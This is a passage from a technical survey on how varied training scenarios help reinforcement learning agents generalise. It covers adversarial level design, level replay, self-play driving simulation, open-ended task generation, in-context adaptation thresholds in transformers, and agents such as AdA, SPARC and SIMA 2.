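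Regret has a stronger theoretical justification. Dennis and colleagues prove that if success always earns clearly more than failure, and some policy succeeds in every scenario where success is possible, then the policy with the smallest worst-case regret also succeeds in all of those scenarios. Training for the highest average return offers no such guarantee, because a policy can do well on average while failing in rare scenarios. But the proof covers only scenarios that the simulator can produce.

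### PAIRED

Dennis and colleagues turned regret into a training method called Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design, or PAIRED. It gets round the unknown best score by training a second agent, the antagonist, alongside the protagonist, which is the agent the developers want. Each round has four steps:

1. The adversary builds a level. In the grid world, it places the agent, then the goal, then blocks one at a time.
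2. The protagonist and the antagonist each attempt the level several times.
3. The algorithm estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. Reinforcement learning updates all three. The adversary and the antagonist earn more when the estimate is high, and the protagonist earns more when it is low.

The adversary now gets no reward for an impossible level, because both agents fail. If the agents also get a bonus for finishing quickly, the antagonist scores higher on easier levels, so the adversary gets the most reward from the easiest level that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist cannot. As the protagonist improves, the levels have to get harder.

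The team tested the agents on mazes that a person had designed, with ten trials for each of five training runs. The PAIRED agents solved one maze, called Labyrinth, in 40% of trials and another, called Maze, in 18%. Agents trained against a score-minimising adversary solved them in 10% and 0% of trials, and agents trained on random levels solved neither. The test mazes were new combinations of the same blocks as the training levels, which random sampling could have produced but almost never would.

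PAIRED is hard to get working well. Its guarantee applies only if training reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither the protagonist nor the adversary and antagonist together could do better by changing strategy, and training may never reach one. The antagonist also only approximates the best possible policy. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) found in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* that the adversary in a car-racing game often settled on simple tracks that happened to suit the antagonist. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) later brought PAIRED roughly level with its rivals, partly by rewarding all three learners for varied behaviour.

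### Prioritized Level Replay

Many of those rivals do without a level designer. Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, take whatever levels a generator supplies and choose which ones the agent should play again:

1. At the start of a run, the algorithm decides at random whether to use a new level or replay an old one.
2. The agent plays the level, and the learning algorithm updates the policy.
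3. The level gets a score, which is the average size of the error in the agent's own predictions of its return.
4. The algorithm ranks the levels by score and updates the probability of replaying each one.

The score does not measure regret directly. The idea is that an agent can predict its return accurately on levels it always solves and on levels it always fails, so large errors should point to levels at the limit of its ability. Scores go out of date as the policy changes, so the replay probabilities combine two distributions:

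$$P_{\text{replay}} = (1-\rho)\,P_S + \rho\,P_C$$

$P_S$ favours levels with high scores, $P_C$ favours levels the agent has not played for a long time, and $\rho$ sets the balance between them. With the settings used for the Procgen games, the selection is so narrow that about nine in ten replays go to the level with the highest current score.

On Procgen, agents that used level replay on 200 training levels per game scored on average 28% higher on new levels than agents that sampled the same levels uniformly. The improvement was statistically significant in 10 of the 16 games. Combining level replay with a method that alters the agent's images during training raised the gain to 76%. In a set of maze puzzles, agents that replayed 6,000 levels did better on new ones than agents that sampled uniformly from about 4 billion, which suggests that variety is of limited use if the agent practises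 on the wrong levels. The replayed levels became harder as training went on, although the algorithm had no information about their difficulty.

*Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* gave Prioritized Level Replay a guarantee like PAIRED's by training the policy only on replayed levels. The agent still plays each new random level, but only to score it. Training on the random levels as well would pull the policy towards doing well in unstructured levels at the expense of its worst cases. The revised method also replaces the original score with one of two estimates of regret. Positive value loss averages the agent's prediction errors, counting only those where it did better than it had predicted. Maximum Monte Carlo takes the highest return the agent has ever had on the level and subtracts the return it now predicts.

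### ACCEL

Level replay can only wait for a good level to turn up, and in a large scenario space that may take a very long time. Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, make new levels by altering good ones. Their method, ACCEL, begins with very simple levels, such as empty rooms, and then repeats the following steps:

1. The algorithm replays a level with high estimated regret, and the policy learns from it.
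2. It makes a few random edits to that level, for instance by adding or removing blocks.
3. The agent plays the edited level without learning from it, which gives an estimate of regret.
4. If the estimate is high enough, the edited level joins the store.

The algorithm also periodically tests new levels from the generator in the same way. The method assumes that a small edit usually changes regret only slightly, so editing one useful level leads to others.

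Parker-Holder and colleagues tested agents on mazes 51 squares wide, with runs up to ten times longer than those in training. The ACCEL agents solved 53%, compared with 25% for level replay, and the other methods failed. The successful agents roughly followed the left-hand rule, keeping to the wall on one side until the exit appeared. They had learned a procedure that works in a maze of any size if all its walls are connected.

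A second experiment tested a new factor. A simulated two-legged walker trained on terrain described by five numbers, which covered stumps, pits and rough ground but not stairs. The team then measured how often it completed each of several courses:

| Test course | Obstacles in training? | Level replay | ACCEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stumps | Yes | 4% | 44% |
| Pits | Yes | 20% | 61% |
| Rough ground | Yes | 23% | 73% |
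| Stairs | No | 2% | 12% |
| Extreme stumps, pits and roughness together | Yes | 1% | 12% |

Better selection helped on stairs too, but the walker still scored far lower there than on single familiar obstacles. This is weak evidence about new factors in general. Stairs are physically similar to a row of stumps, so the walker's experience was partly relevant. The walker scored just as low on extreme mixtures of familiar obstacles, so the stairs may have been difficult as well as new.

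### Measuring learnability directly

Level replay and ACCEL depend on estimates of regret, and Rutherford and colleagues found that the usual estimates are poor. They tested these estimates in a simulator much like the delivery robot's, in which a wheeled robot with a laser range sensor has to reach a goal without hitting anything. They collected 2,500 levels, spread evenly from never solved to always solved, and compared each level's estimated regret with the robot's actual success rate.

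Maximum Monte Carlo did not correlate with learnability and tended to rise slightly with the success rate, although regret on solvable levels should fall as success rises. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability, but it was so noisy that levels the robot had already mastered often got high scores. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the robot, which sees little of its surroundings, is bad at predicting its own return, and both regret estimates rely on those predictions.

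Their alternative, Sampling for Learnability, measures success by direct trial:

1. Generate 5,000 random levels and run the current policy on all of them without training.
2. Calculate $p(1-p)$ for each level and keep the 1,000 with the highest values.
3. Train the policy for 50 updates, taking half the levels from this store and half at random.
4. Discard the store and start again with the improved policy.

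These numbers are the defaults. The trial runs take extra computing time, so the team gave the method fewer training updates in two of the four test environments to make the comparison fair.

Rutherford and colleagues also changed how such agents are tested. Researchers had usually judged them on a few hand-designed mazes, which reveal little about the worst cases. The new test ran each agent on 10,000 random but solvable levels, then reran it on the small percentage where it did worst, because some levels look bad in the first run by chance. In the robot simulator, all the methods had similar averages over the full set, but learnability sampling did clearly better on the worst levels. With several robots moving at once, the leading regret-based methods failed to beat plain random sampling, while learnability sampling beat them all.

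The regret estimates appear to be at fault, since true regret works well where it is available. In the simulator with a single robot, the team could check which levels were solvable and rank those by the robot's failure rate, which is close to true regret. This ranking performed as well as learnability sampling. Without the solvability check, it did badly because impossible levels went to the top. ACCEL's success may therefore owe more to its editing and simple starting levels than to its regret estimate. When Parker-Holder and colleagues tested those two features separately, both improved performance, and the simple starting levels mattered more for the walker.

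*TRACED* (2025) and *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) both propose better estimates of regret. Mead and colleagues also give the level designer more frequent feedback while it builds a level, and report that the two changes together consistently beat existing methods, especially in larger environments. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) selects the task as well as the level, so the agent's goal can change too. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) still uses the original mixture of score and time since last play.

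### Other drivers as a source of scenarios

The developers of level replay doubted that simulation could fully capture car driving, because a completely faithful simulator would require solving the driving problem itself. Self-play avoids part of this difficulty by using copies of the policy as the other road users. *TerraZero* (2026) explains that the traffic becomes more competent as the policy improves, so situations get harder without anyone designing them.

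Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, did this with a simulator called GIGAFLOW, which ran 38,400 worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users. A full training run covered 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in less than ten days on a single machine with eight graphics processors. The team estimated the cost at under $5 per million kilometres, which puts the full run at less than $8,000.

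The road network was small, with eight maps totalling 136 km of lanes, which the simulator stretched, skewed and mirrored at random. Most of the variety came from the traffic. One neural network controlled every car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian, but each had its own size, destination and reward weights. Some drivers were cautious, others were likely to run red lights, and a few would drive against the traffic. For each road user it controlled, the policy received that road user's reward weights but not those of the others, so it had to cope with drivers whose intentions it could not observe. Zipper merging and turning round to avoid an accident both emerged without being scripted.

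Most driving is uneventful, so GIGAFLOW also filtered its training data. It discarded up to 80% of the recorded moments and kept those in which an action had turned out noticeably better or worse than the network had predicted. This resembles level replay applied to single moments of a drive.

The team then tested one policy, with no further training, on three driving benchmarks. It beat the best previous system on each, including systems trained on that benchmark's data. It had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenarios on nuPlan and 187 in 44,097 on Waymax. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed every collision and judged that the policy could have avoided none of those on nuPlan and five of those on Waymax. Many of the rest began with the vehicles already overlapping, or involved a simulated road user that drove or walked into the car.

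These results are good evidence that the policy can handle new combinations. Its training included neither the real street layouts used in two of the benchmarks nor any recorded human driving. It also handled left-hand traffic, though the mirrored maps had probably given it practice. The tests on real street layouts lasted only 8 to 14 seconds each. The other cars in them followed lanes or recorded human routes, but a standard formula controlled how they drove, so the policy was not responding to real human reactions.

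In long simulations where every other road user was a copy of the same policy, set to put safety first, the policy drove more than 3 million km between incidents. The team had also reduced the random disturbances used in training. American drivers average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash. The simulated figure shows that the copies drive well with one another, but it doesn't estimate how safely the policy would drive among people.

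GIGAFLOW also left most of perception out of the simulation. The policy received the positions, sizes and speeds of nearby road users as numbers, with some noise and some vehicles hidden. *Pictura* (2026) objects that hardly any on-board sensor could supply this information. The simulator represented every fixed obstacle as a stationary vehicle, so it could not represent a flooded street. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues acknowledge that they did not model perception closely and that the policy has never driven a real car.

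Other teams have started to fill these gaps. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) trains policies by self-play from simple images instead of lists of objects. Copies of a single policy may also settle on driving conventions that people do not share, so *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) adds a small amount of human driving data. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce GIGAFLOW's results with different software, as a step towards driving in the Estonian city of Tartu. Its policies performed worse than GIGAFLOW's. This does not refute the original result, because the team had made major changes to the training, but the method is evidently not easy to repeat.

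### Systems that invent tasks

In self-play the road users' behaviour can change without limit, but the task is always driving. Some researchers want the tasks themselves to keep changing. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, created a system that invents obstacle courses for a two-legged walker and trains walkers to complete them. *Co-optimising Robot Morphology and Controller in a Simulated Open-Ended Environment* (2021) sets out its main loop in three steps:

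1. POET makes new courses by randomly altering existing ones whose walkers have reached a minimum score.
2. It trains each walker on its own course.
3. It periodically tests every walker on every course. If a visitor does better than the resident, a copy of the visitor takes over.

POET's third step lets skills learned on one course help with another. Wang and colleagues found that POET solved many courses that a walker could not learn by training on them directly or on a series of courses leading straight to them. Some solutions depended on earlier training on a course that nobody would have chosen as preparation.

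POET produces a collection of specialists, whereas ACCEL trains one generalist. ACCEL reached courses of similar difficulty with less than 0.5% of the simulated steps that POET used, but its walkers had little success on six very hard courses taken from POET's results. This test somewhat favours POET, because each of its specialists had to solve only one exact version of its course.

POET's inventions also stay within a narrow range. It adjusts a few numbers that describe terrain, so it could never come up with a locked door. Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, remove that restriction by having a language model write each new task as a computer program. The program defines the simulated world, the reward and the conditions for ending a run. The system works as follows:

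1. It picks a task at random from an archive and retrieves the tasks most similar to it, including ones that agents failed to learn.
2. A language model reads these and proposes a new task in ordinary words, such as crossing a bridge with moving segments. The task should be interesting and neither too easy nor too hard.
3. A language model turns the description into Python code. If the code does not run, the model gets the error message and tries again, up to five times.
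4. Another check compares the task with similar ones in the archive and rejects it if it is not interestingly different.
5. An agent trains on the task by reinforcement learning, and an automatic detector decides whether it has succeeded.
6. The task goes into the archive as a success or, after repeated attempts, as a failure.

The checks for interest are needed because selecting for learnability alone would allow endless trivial variations, such as kicking a ball into a goal from slightly different positions. Faldor and colleagues took this idea from *OMNI* (2023), which uses a language model to predict what people would find interesting. There, selecting tasks for both interest and learning progress worked better than selecting for learning progress alone.

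OMNI-EPIC weakens one of the main limits on scenario-based training, because a language model might add a factor to the scenario space that the developers have not thought of. If asked for new tasks for a delivery robot, the model could well generate one that involves a door with a notice on it, and the robot could then practise with such doors.

In the published version, however, the code has to run in one physics simulator, and the agent is a small wheeled robot with six possible actions. The system also trains a separate agent for each task, as POET does. A growing archive therefore shows that the system can produce varied tasks and solve them one by one, but not that any single agent can handle a task it has not practised.

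### How long the novelty lasts

POET and OMNI-EPIC both aim at open-endedness. On the definition by Hughes and colleagues, a system's products, or artefacts, must stay both novel and learnable to an observer. Let $\ell(t,T)$ be the observer's error in predicting artefact $T$ after seeing the first $t$. Novelty means that a harder artefact is always still to come:

$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

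Learnability means that a longer history always makes a given artefact easier to predict:

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

A television showing random static fails the first test because, once the observer has learned the static's statistics, it never becomes less predictable. A television that jumps between unrelated channels also fails, because seeing earlier channels doesn't help the observer predict the next one.

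Domain randomisation with fixed ranges makes each corridor different, but an observer who has worked out the ranges has nothing more to learn. PAIRED and ACCEL give the observer more to learn for a while, since their levels become more complex as the agent improves. But a grid of fixed size allows only a finite number of mazes, so the levels must eventually stop surprising the observer.

Hughes and colleagues call a system finitely open-ended if it meets their definition of open-endedness up to some time limit. Their example is AdA, an agent trained in a simulated three-dimensional world on tasks chosen from 25 billion possibilities by a form of level replay. To a human observer, the agent kept acquiring surprising new abilities for about a month. The novelty then began to level off because the tasks were not rich enough and the agent's neural network was not large enough.

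GIGAFLOW probably meets the definition for a shorter time, if its successive policies count as the artefacts. Some skills, such as merging three streams of traffic without lights, became reliable only near the end of its ten-day run. But its scores on all three benchmarks levelled off during that run, and anything it learned afterwards would still be about driving.

No comparable estimate exists for POET or OMNI-EPIC. *Enhanced POET* (2020), a follow-up, acknowledges that POET's first test domain was limited and that it lacked a general measure of open-ended progress. With only a handful of terrain settings, the original was almost certainly finitely open-ended at best. OMNI-EPIC has no such list of settings to exhaust, and Faldor and colleagues believe it could continue indefinitely, though no finite run could prove that. The limit might come from the physics simulator, the language model's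 stock of ideas, or the observer. Hughes and colleagues point out that people who forget earlier artefacts can't use them to understand later ones, so an archive can outgrow human memory and stop being learnable even while the system is still adding new artefacts to it.

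## What a system learns from varied training

Even with good scenarios, a system can learn very different policies that earn the same return in training. It may learn a separate response to each scenario, which helps only if those scenarios come up again. It may learn one cautious way of behaving that works acceptably everywhere. Or it may learn a procedure for identifying its situation and adapting to it. These policies cannot be distinguished by training scores alone, as Cobbe and colleagues found when they put their game levels in random order.

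### A robot that tests the floor

Suppose the delivery robot can safely travel at 1 m/s on a slippery floor and at 3 m/s on a dry one. The two floors are equally common and look the same to its camera.

A robot that stores responses might remember that the training corridor with a green noticeboard was slippery. This memory is useless in a new building, and if a dry corridor there has a green noticeboard, the robot could wrongly treat it as slippery.

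A robot that cannot tell the floors apart has to travel at 1 m/s everywhere. A compromise speed of 2 m/s would make it skid on half of its runs. The cautious policy is safe in any building with these two kinds of floor, but on dry floors the robot travels at only a third of the speed it safely could.

A third robot starts each run at 1 m/s, brakes sharply, and compares how far its wheels turned with how far it moved. If they disagree, it stays at 1 m/s. Otherwise it speeds up to 3 m/s. If the test takes $\tau$ seconds of a run lasting $T$ seconds, its average speed over the two floors is:

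$$\bar{v} = \frac{1}{2}\cdot 1 + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1\cdot\tau + 3\,(T-\tau)}{T} = 2 - \frac{\tau}{T}$$

With a two-second test in a one-minute run, the average is 1.97 m/s, nearly double the cautious robot's speed.

Even this robot may have learned only to sort floors into "slippery" and "dry" and use one speed for each. On a floor where 2 m/s is safe, it would then pick one of its two training speeds. If it had learned how the safe speed depends on the amount of slip, it could pick 2 m/s, although no training floor required that speed.

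### How a network adapts with its weights fixed

The robot that tests the floor changes its behaviour during a run, but its network's weights stay the same. What changes is the network's input. A policy with memory chooses its action from the current observation $o_t$ and a record $h_t$ of recent observations and actions:

$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid o_t, h_t)$$

Training can turn this into a test of the floor as follows:

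1. The simulator picks a floor at the start of each run and does not tell the policy which one it is.
2. Early in training, the robot brakes and speeds up more or less at random.
3. In runs where braking produced a slip, driving slowly afterwards earned a higher return. In runs where it did not, driving fast did.
4. The learning algorithm strengthens both patterns, so the weights come to encode a rule that leads from the record to a speed.
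5. Braking early now leads to better choices later, so the algorithm makes early braking more likely too.

After training, the developers freeze the weights. In a new corridor, the same network processes a new record and outputs a suitable speed. Researchers call this meta-reinforcement learning, because slow learning through weight changes produces a faster learning procedure that runs in the network's memory. The robot hand adapted in this way when it partly recovered after one of its joints stopped working.

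Varying the physics in training does not guarantee that a policy needs to infer the hidden setting. In *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?*, Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues (2026) measured how much knowing that setting improves prediction of the next state when the current state and action are already known. In one test, a hidden wind pushed an agent around a small grid. Knowing the wind added 0.871 nats of information per step when every position the agent could occupy was counted equally, but only 0.077 nats at the positions the agent actually reached. The figure fell because the wind had usually pushed the agent somewhere that revealed the wind's direction, or against a wall where the wind no longer mattered.

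When the team moved the agent to a random position every two steps, the value of knowing the wind rose from 0.078 to 0.723. The agent moved at random throughout and the team trained no policies, so a skilled agent's numbers could differ. But the point also applies to the delivery robot, because if its sensors register slipping at every moment, a policy with no memory could choose the right speed as well as one with memory.

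### How many tasks it takes

The clearest evidence that variety changes what a network learns comes from a problem much simpler than driving. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to work out a hidden rule from examples. Each rule is a list of eight coefficients, $\mathbf{w}$, which turns eight input numbers, $\mathbf{x}$, into one output with some random noise:

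$$y = \mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{x} + \varepsilon$$

The network receives up to 16 examples of one rule and predicts each output from the examples before it. The team drew $M$ rules at random, then trained the network only on those, with fresh inputs each time. They then tested it on new rules from the same distribution.

This problem has two ideal solutions to compare the network with. Someone who knows that only the $M$ training rules can occur should average them, giving the most weight to those that fit the examples best:

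$$\hat{\mathbf{w}} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\,\mathbf{w}^{(i)}, \qquad p_i \propto \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{j}\big(y_j - \mathbf{w}^{(i)\top}\mathbf{x}_j\big)^2\Big)$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. This method amounts to looking a rule up in a stored list. Someone who expects any rule from the full distribution should calculate the coefficients directly from the examples, by a standard method called ridge regression:

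$$\hat{\mathbf{w}} = \big(\mathbf{X}^{\top}\mathbf{X} + \sigma^2\mathbf{I}\big)^{-1}\mathbf{X}^{\top}\mathbf{y}$$

$\mathbf{X}$ and $\mathbf{y}$ contain the inputs and outputs of the examples, and $\mathbf{I}$ is the identity matrix.

With up to about 64 training rules, the transformer performed like the lookup method, excellent on the rules it had trained on and poor on new ones. It did better on new rules as the number of training rules grew. Below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 rules, training on more examples of each rule made the transformer behave more like the lookup method, whereas above it the extra examples made it behave more like ridge regression, and it handled new rules almost as well as any method could.

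This is surprising because the training objective favours the lookup method, which always has the lowest possible error on the training rules. When the team increased the number of coefficients from 8 to 16 and then to 32, the threshold only about doubled each time, although the space of possible rules grows exponentially, so the switch can't be explained by the network having seen enough rules to cover the whole space. The threshold also depends on the learner. A smaller transformer switched somewhere between 2,048 and 4,096 rules.

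Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found separate circuits for the two strategies. Their small transformer predicted sequences of ten symbols, where a table of probabilities (a Markov chain) determined which symbol was likely to follow which. With few tables in training, the network condensed each sequence into a code for one of the tables it had stored. When the team transplanted the code from one sequence into another, the network's predictions followed the transplanted table. With many tables, the network instead based its predictions on counts of what had followed the current symbol earlier in the sequence.

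Gibson and colleagues also found that generalisation can be temporary. Below about 94 tables, the counting circuit never formed. Between 94 and roughly 7,000, it formed, but the network switched to memorising after enough further training. Above 7,000, a figure the team extrapolated from shorter experiments, the network probably cannot store all the tables, so it keeps counting. The lower threshold seems to result from a race between the two circuits, since slowing the growth of the counting circuit roughly doubled the number of tables needed.

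*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) reports similar switches in three other problems and explains them as a trade-off between how well a strategy fits the training data and how complex it is. In the experiments, the time before models switched to memorising grew faster than the number of tasks. A policy that keeps training on a fixed set of scenarios may therefore lose an ability to generalise that it had earlier.

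All these tests used new tasks from the same distribution as the training tasks, so they tested new combinations. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, came closer to testing new values. They treated each rule as a direction in ten-dimensional space and trained networks only on directions within a certain angle of a central one. Networks trained within narrow angles failed outside them. Once the angle reached about 120 degrees, the networks did equally well in every direction, including some 55 degrees from any they had trained on. With noisy examples, the same result required an angle of about 135 degrees.

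The spread of the tasks therefore matters as well as their number. But in ten dimensions, about 94% of all directions lie within 120 degrees of the centre, so very little of the space was new. The rules were also all linear, and the experiment included nothing equivalent to a new factor.

Robot tasks vary in more ways than lists of coefficients do, and developers usually have far fewer robot tasks to train on. *Vintix* (2025) describes a transformer trained to improve at robot tasks by trial and error, using the attempts held in its memory. On unseen tasks, it reached 47% of expert performance at unlocking a door and 31% at opening one inwards, but it did no better than chance at picking objects from a bin and worse than chance with a kettle. Its developers note that even research on toy problems has used many more training tasks. *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual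 Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that more varied training environments improved test results, although entirely new environments remained difficult for every method it compared.

### XLand and AdA

One way to get enough tasks is to generate them. DeepMind built XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world in which a program combines floor plans, objects, other players and goals. A goal is a condition such as having a yellow sphere near a black cube, and the agent receives it as a code. According to *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), DeepMind trained the agents in generations, each of which started by imitating the best agent from the previous one. The final agents were tested on held-out tasks, which were new combinations of the elements they had trained with. They failed completely on only a small share of these tasks, and people could not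 do those either.

Unlike the XLand agents, DeepMind's next agent, AdA, had to discover hidden rules by experimenting. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes AdA's world, which adds rules for what happens when objects touch. For example, a yellow sphere touching a black cube might make both disappear and a purple cube appear. The simulator can hide all or part of a rule, so an agent that needs a purple cube has to try combinations, some of which destroy objects it needs. AdA trained on a pool of tasks sampled in advance from more than $10^{40}$ possible tasks.

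AdA practised each task for one to six trials of 10 to 40 seconds. The world reset after every trial, but AdA's memory was cleared only when the task changed. It could therefore earn more reward by using an early trial to find out the rules and a later one to apply them. The level replay method that chose its tasks scored only the last trial, which favoured tasks where AdA still had something to learn after experimenting.

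On held-out tasks, AdA tried things out, found a solution and then refined it, with its weights fixed throughout. In a comparison on 30 tasks, it needed about as much time as people who had practised in the same world. Networks that could look back at individual past moments were able to adapt, but a plain recurrent network, which compresses its whole history into one running summary, could not adapt at all.

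AdA is the best example here of a learned procedure for finding things out. But its test tasks were new only in how they combined familiar elements, because people wrote them in the same language of objects, conditions and goals that generated the training tasks. An object that followed a different kind of rule, such as changing on its own after a minute, would have been a new factor.

Memory also helps in more realistic buildings. *Remember to be Curious* (2026) trained a simulated drone to explore scans of 800 indoor spaces, rewarding it for reaching views that could not be predicted from the scene as reconstructed so far. In 86 other scanned buildings, mostly offices, the drone saw an average of 82% of each building in 1,024 steps, without a map. Versions with less memory kept going round in circles. These buildings were also new combinations of rooms and corridors much like those in training.

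### A hundred unfamiliar cars

In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC*, Grooten, MacAlpine and colleagues (2026) tested whether a policy could drive racing cars more unusual than those it had trained on. They ranked about 500 cars from the racing game Gran Turismo 7 by how unusual their mass, size, weight distribution, engine type and other features were. A single policy trained on the more ordinary 80% and then drove the other 20%, about 100 cars.

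The method, SPARC, trains two networks together. An expert network receives the car's specifications and condenses them into a short code, $z$. An adapter network does not get the specifications. It receives the last 50 observations and actions and learns to estimate the same code from how the car has been handling, by minimising the squared error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[(z - \hat{z})^2\big]$$

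The adapter does the driving in training and is the only network used in the test.

The table shows the share of unfamiliar cars that completed a lap, averaged over three training runs. Rapid Motor Adaptation is an older method that trains the expert first, then the adapter.

| Policy | Grand Valley | Nürburgring | Catalunya Rallycross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current observation only | 95% | 82% | 100% |
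| Observation and recent history | 93% | 87% | 99% |
| Rapid Motor Adaptation | 97% | 78% | 100% |
| SPARC | 98% | 89% | 100% |
| Observation and car's specifications | 91% | 90% | 85% |

Policies given the specifications did worse than SPARC on two of the tracks, although they had the best information. They had probably never learned what to do with values so far from those in training, whereas the way an unusual car moves may still resemble movement seen in training. Similarly, the delivery robot could do better by testing the floor than by reading a label with a friction value it has never encountered.

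The policy with no memory also did well, completing laps with 95% of the unfamiliar cars on one track and all of them on another, where it was slightly faster than SPARC. Either one way of driving suits most cars, or the current observation already shows how the car handles, as Smirnov and colleagues would predict. In-context adaptation helped most on the Nürburgring, which is 25 km long and has varied surfaces. SPARC's lead over Rapid Motor Adaptation on Grand Valley could be due to chance.

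Grooten and colleagues also varied the engine power and mass of one ordinary car. They trained with values from 75% to 125% of normal and tested from 50% to 150%. SPARC completed a lap in 99.9% of the settings outside the trained range, compared with 98.8% for the policy without memory.

Then the game's developers changed its physics in an update. SPARC, trained only on the old physics, still completed laps with more than 95% of the unusual cars, compared with about 90% for the policy that received the specifications. The specifications had no entry for the change, so it was nominally a new factor. But its effects must have reached the policy through the car's handling, which training had varied in hundreds of ways.

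### SIMA 2 in unfamiliar games

AdA and SPARC learned everything from their simulators. SIMA 2, a game-playing agent from Google DeepMind, starts from Gemini, a general AI model already trained on vast amounts of text, images and video. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes how the team trained a small version of Gemini on recordings of people playing in seven commercial games and three research environments. They then used reinforcement learning on tasks that a program could check. The agent sees the screen, receives instructions in words and operates a keyboard and mouse. In the games it trained on, it succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor, SIMA 1, and nearly as often as experienced players.

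The team then tested SIMA 2 in two games it had not trained on. In ASKA, a game about building a Viking village, SIMA 1 could do little more than open the map or pick up a nearby object, whereas SIMA 2 could find a campfire and use unfamiliar menus. In Minecraft, SIMA 2 succeeded at least once on 26 of 50 tasks, and SIMA 1 on two. People with gaming experience who had never played these games succeeded on their first attempt at 32% of a sample of ASKA tasks and 19% of a sample of Minecraft tasks. The team thinks SIMA 2 is approaching this level, but warns against a direct comparison because people failed mostly by running out of time, while the agent failed mostly by exploring badly. People also improved so quickly that the team could treat them as beginners for only two or three tasks.

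One objection is that the new games, ASKA and Minecraft, resemble several of the training games, which also involve gathering materials, making tools, fighting and building. The team acknowledges the similarity. On this view, SIMA 2 mainly met familiar activities in new combinations, with unfamiliar graphics and menus.

The team replies with two further tests. The first was in The Gunk, a story-based game in which the player cleans up a planet with a handheld suction device. None of the training games had anything like it. SIMA 2 got through the first 15 to 20 minutes, working out how to use the device from the words "absorb" and "hold" on the screen. The team also placed it in realistic landscapes and streets generated by Genie 3, where it reached the places it was asked to find, although it had trained only in games and research environments.

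This answers part of the objection. An agent trained on those ten environments used the suction device, a new factor, without further training. But a person gave it instructions throughout The Gunk, and the team reported no success rates for either test. The device also came with written directions, which Gemini could already read. The whole system coped with a new factor, as a delivery robot does when it reads a notice on a door, but this does not show that the agent learned to do so by practising in other games.

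SIMA 2 can also improve in a new game by further training on its own attempts, with Gemini setting the tasks and scoring the results. On a fixed set of ASKA tasks, it initially succeeded at fewer than a quarter. After several rounds of training, it succeeded at all of them and scored higher on average than experienced players. The same process in Genie 3's city scenes also improved its performance on most tasks in natural landscapes. These results are evidence of how well it learns from practice, not of zero-shot generalisation or in-context adaptation.

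### What pretraining contributes and what practice contributes

*SIMA 2* reports that, without any training on games, the small Gemini model succeeded on 3.2% of tasks in the ten training environments and a larger one on 7.0%, even after considerable work on their instructions. Knowledge from text and video was therefore not enough to operate a game with a keyboard and mouse, and the agent learned to do so from the scenarios.

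Practice without a language model was not enough either. SIMA 1 had trained on many of the same games as SIMA 2 and used pretrained networks to process images, but it learned language only from the instructions in its game data. It did reasonably well in familiar games but could do almost nothing in Minecraft, which was new to it. SIMA 2 also had abilities that can only have come from pretraining. It could follow instructions in French, German and Mandarin, or in emojis, although all its game recordings were in English. When asked to go to the house the colour of a ripe tomato, it went to the red one.

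SIMA 2 seems to have learned how to act from scenarios, while pretraining supplied much of what it needed to recognise things and decide what to do in an unfamiliar game. The comparison is rough, because SIMA 2 also had more training data and an extra stage of reinforcement learning. A cleaner comparison would test Gemini without the scenario training in ASKA and The Gunk as well, and would train an agent without a language model on exactly the same games as SIMA 2. Minecraft is especially unsuitable for separating the two contributions, because the internet is full of guides to it. ASKA is better, since it came out only in June 2024.

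By the end, game training had also lowered the model's scores relative to the original Gemini, by 8% on a programming test, 15% on a mathematics test and 20% on a science test.

Pretraining data can come from simulation rather than human text and video. *Beyond Imitation* (Sheng, Bai and colleagues, 2026) started with a robot navigation model pretrained on a large collection of simulated routes. The model reached its goal in 52.0% of runs in unseen homes, and reinforcement learning in a handful of other simulated homes raised this to 58.7%. Most of the model's ability came from pretraining, which was itself a form of scenario-based training.

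### Varying the rules for language agents

Language agents already have broad knowledge from pretraining, so a developer has to decide what kind of practice would add most. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, argue that developers have concentrated on the wrong kinds of variety. They distinguish three things that developers can increase:

- **Trajectories** are records of attempts. An agent might practise the same requests in one email program thousands of times.
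- **Tasks** are goals and starting conditions. The agent might practise many different requests in that program.
- **Environments** are sets of rules that determine which actions are available, what they do, and what the agent observes afterwards. The agent might practise in many programs with different commands and error messages.

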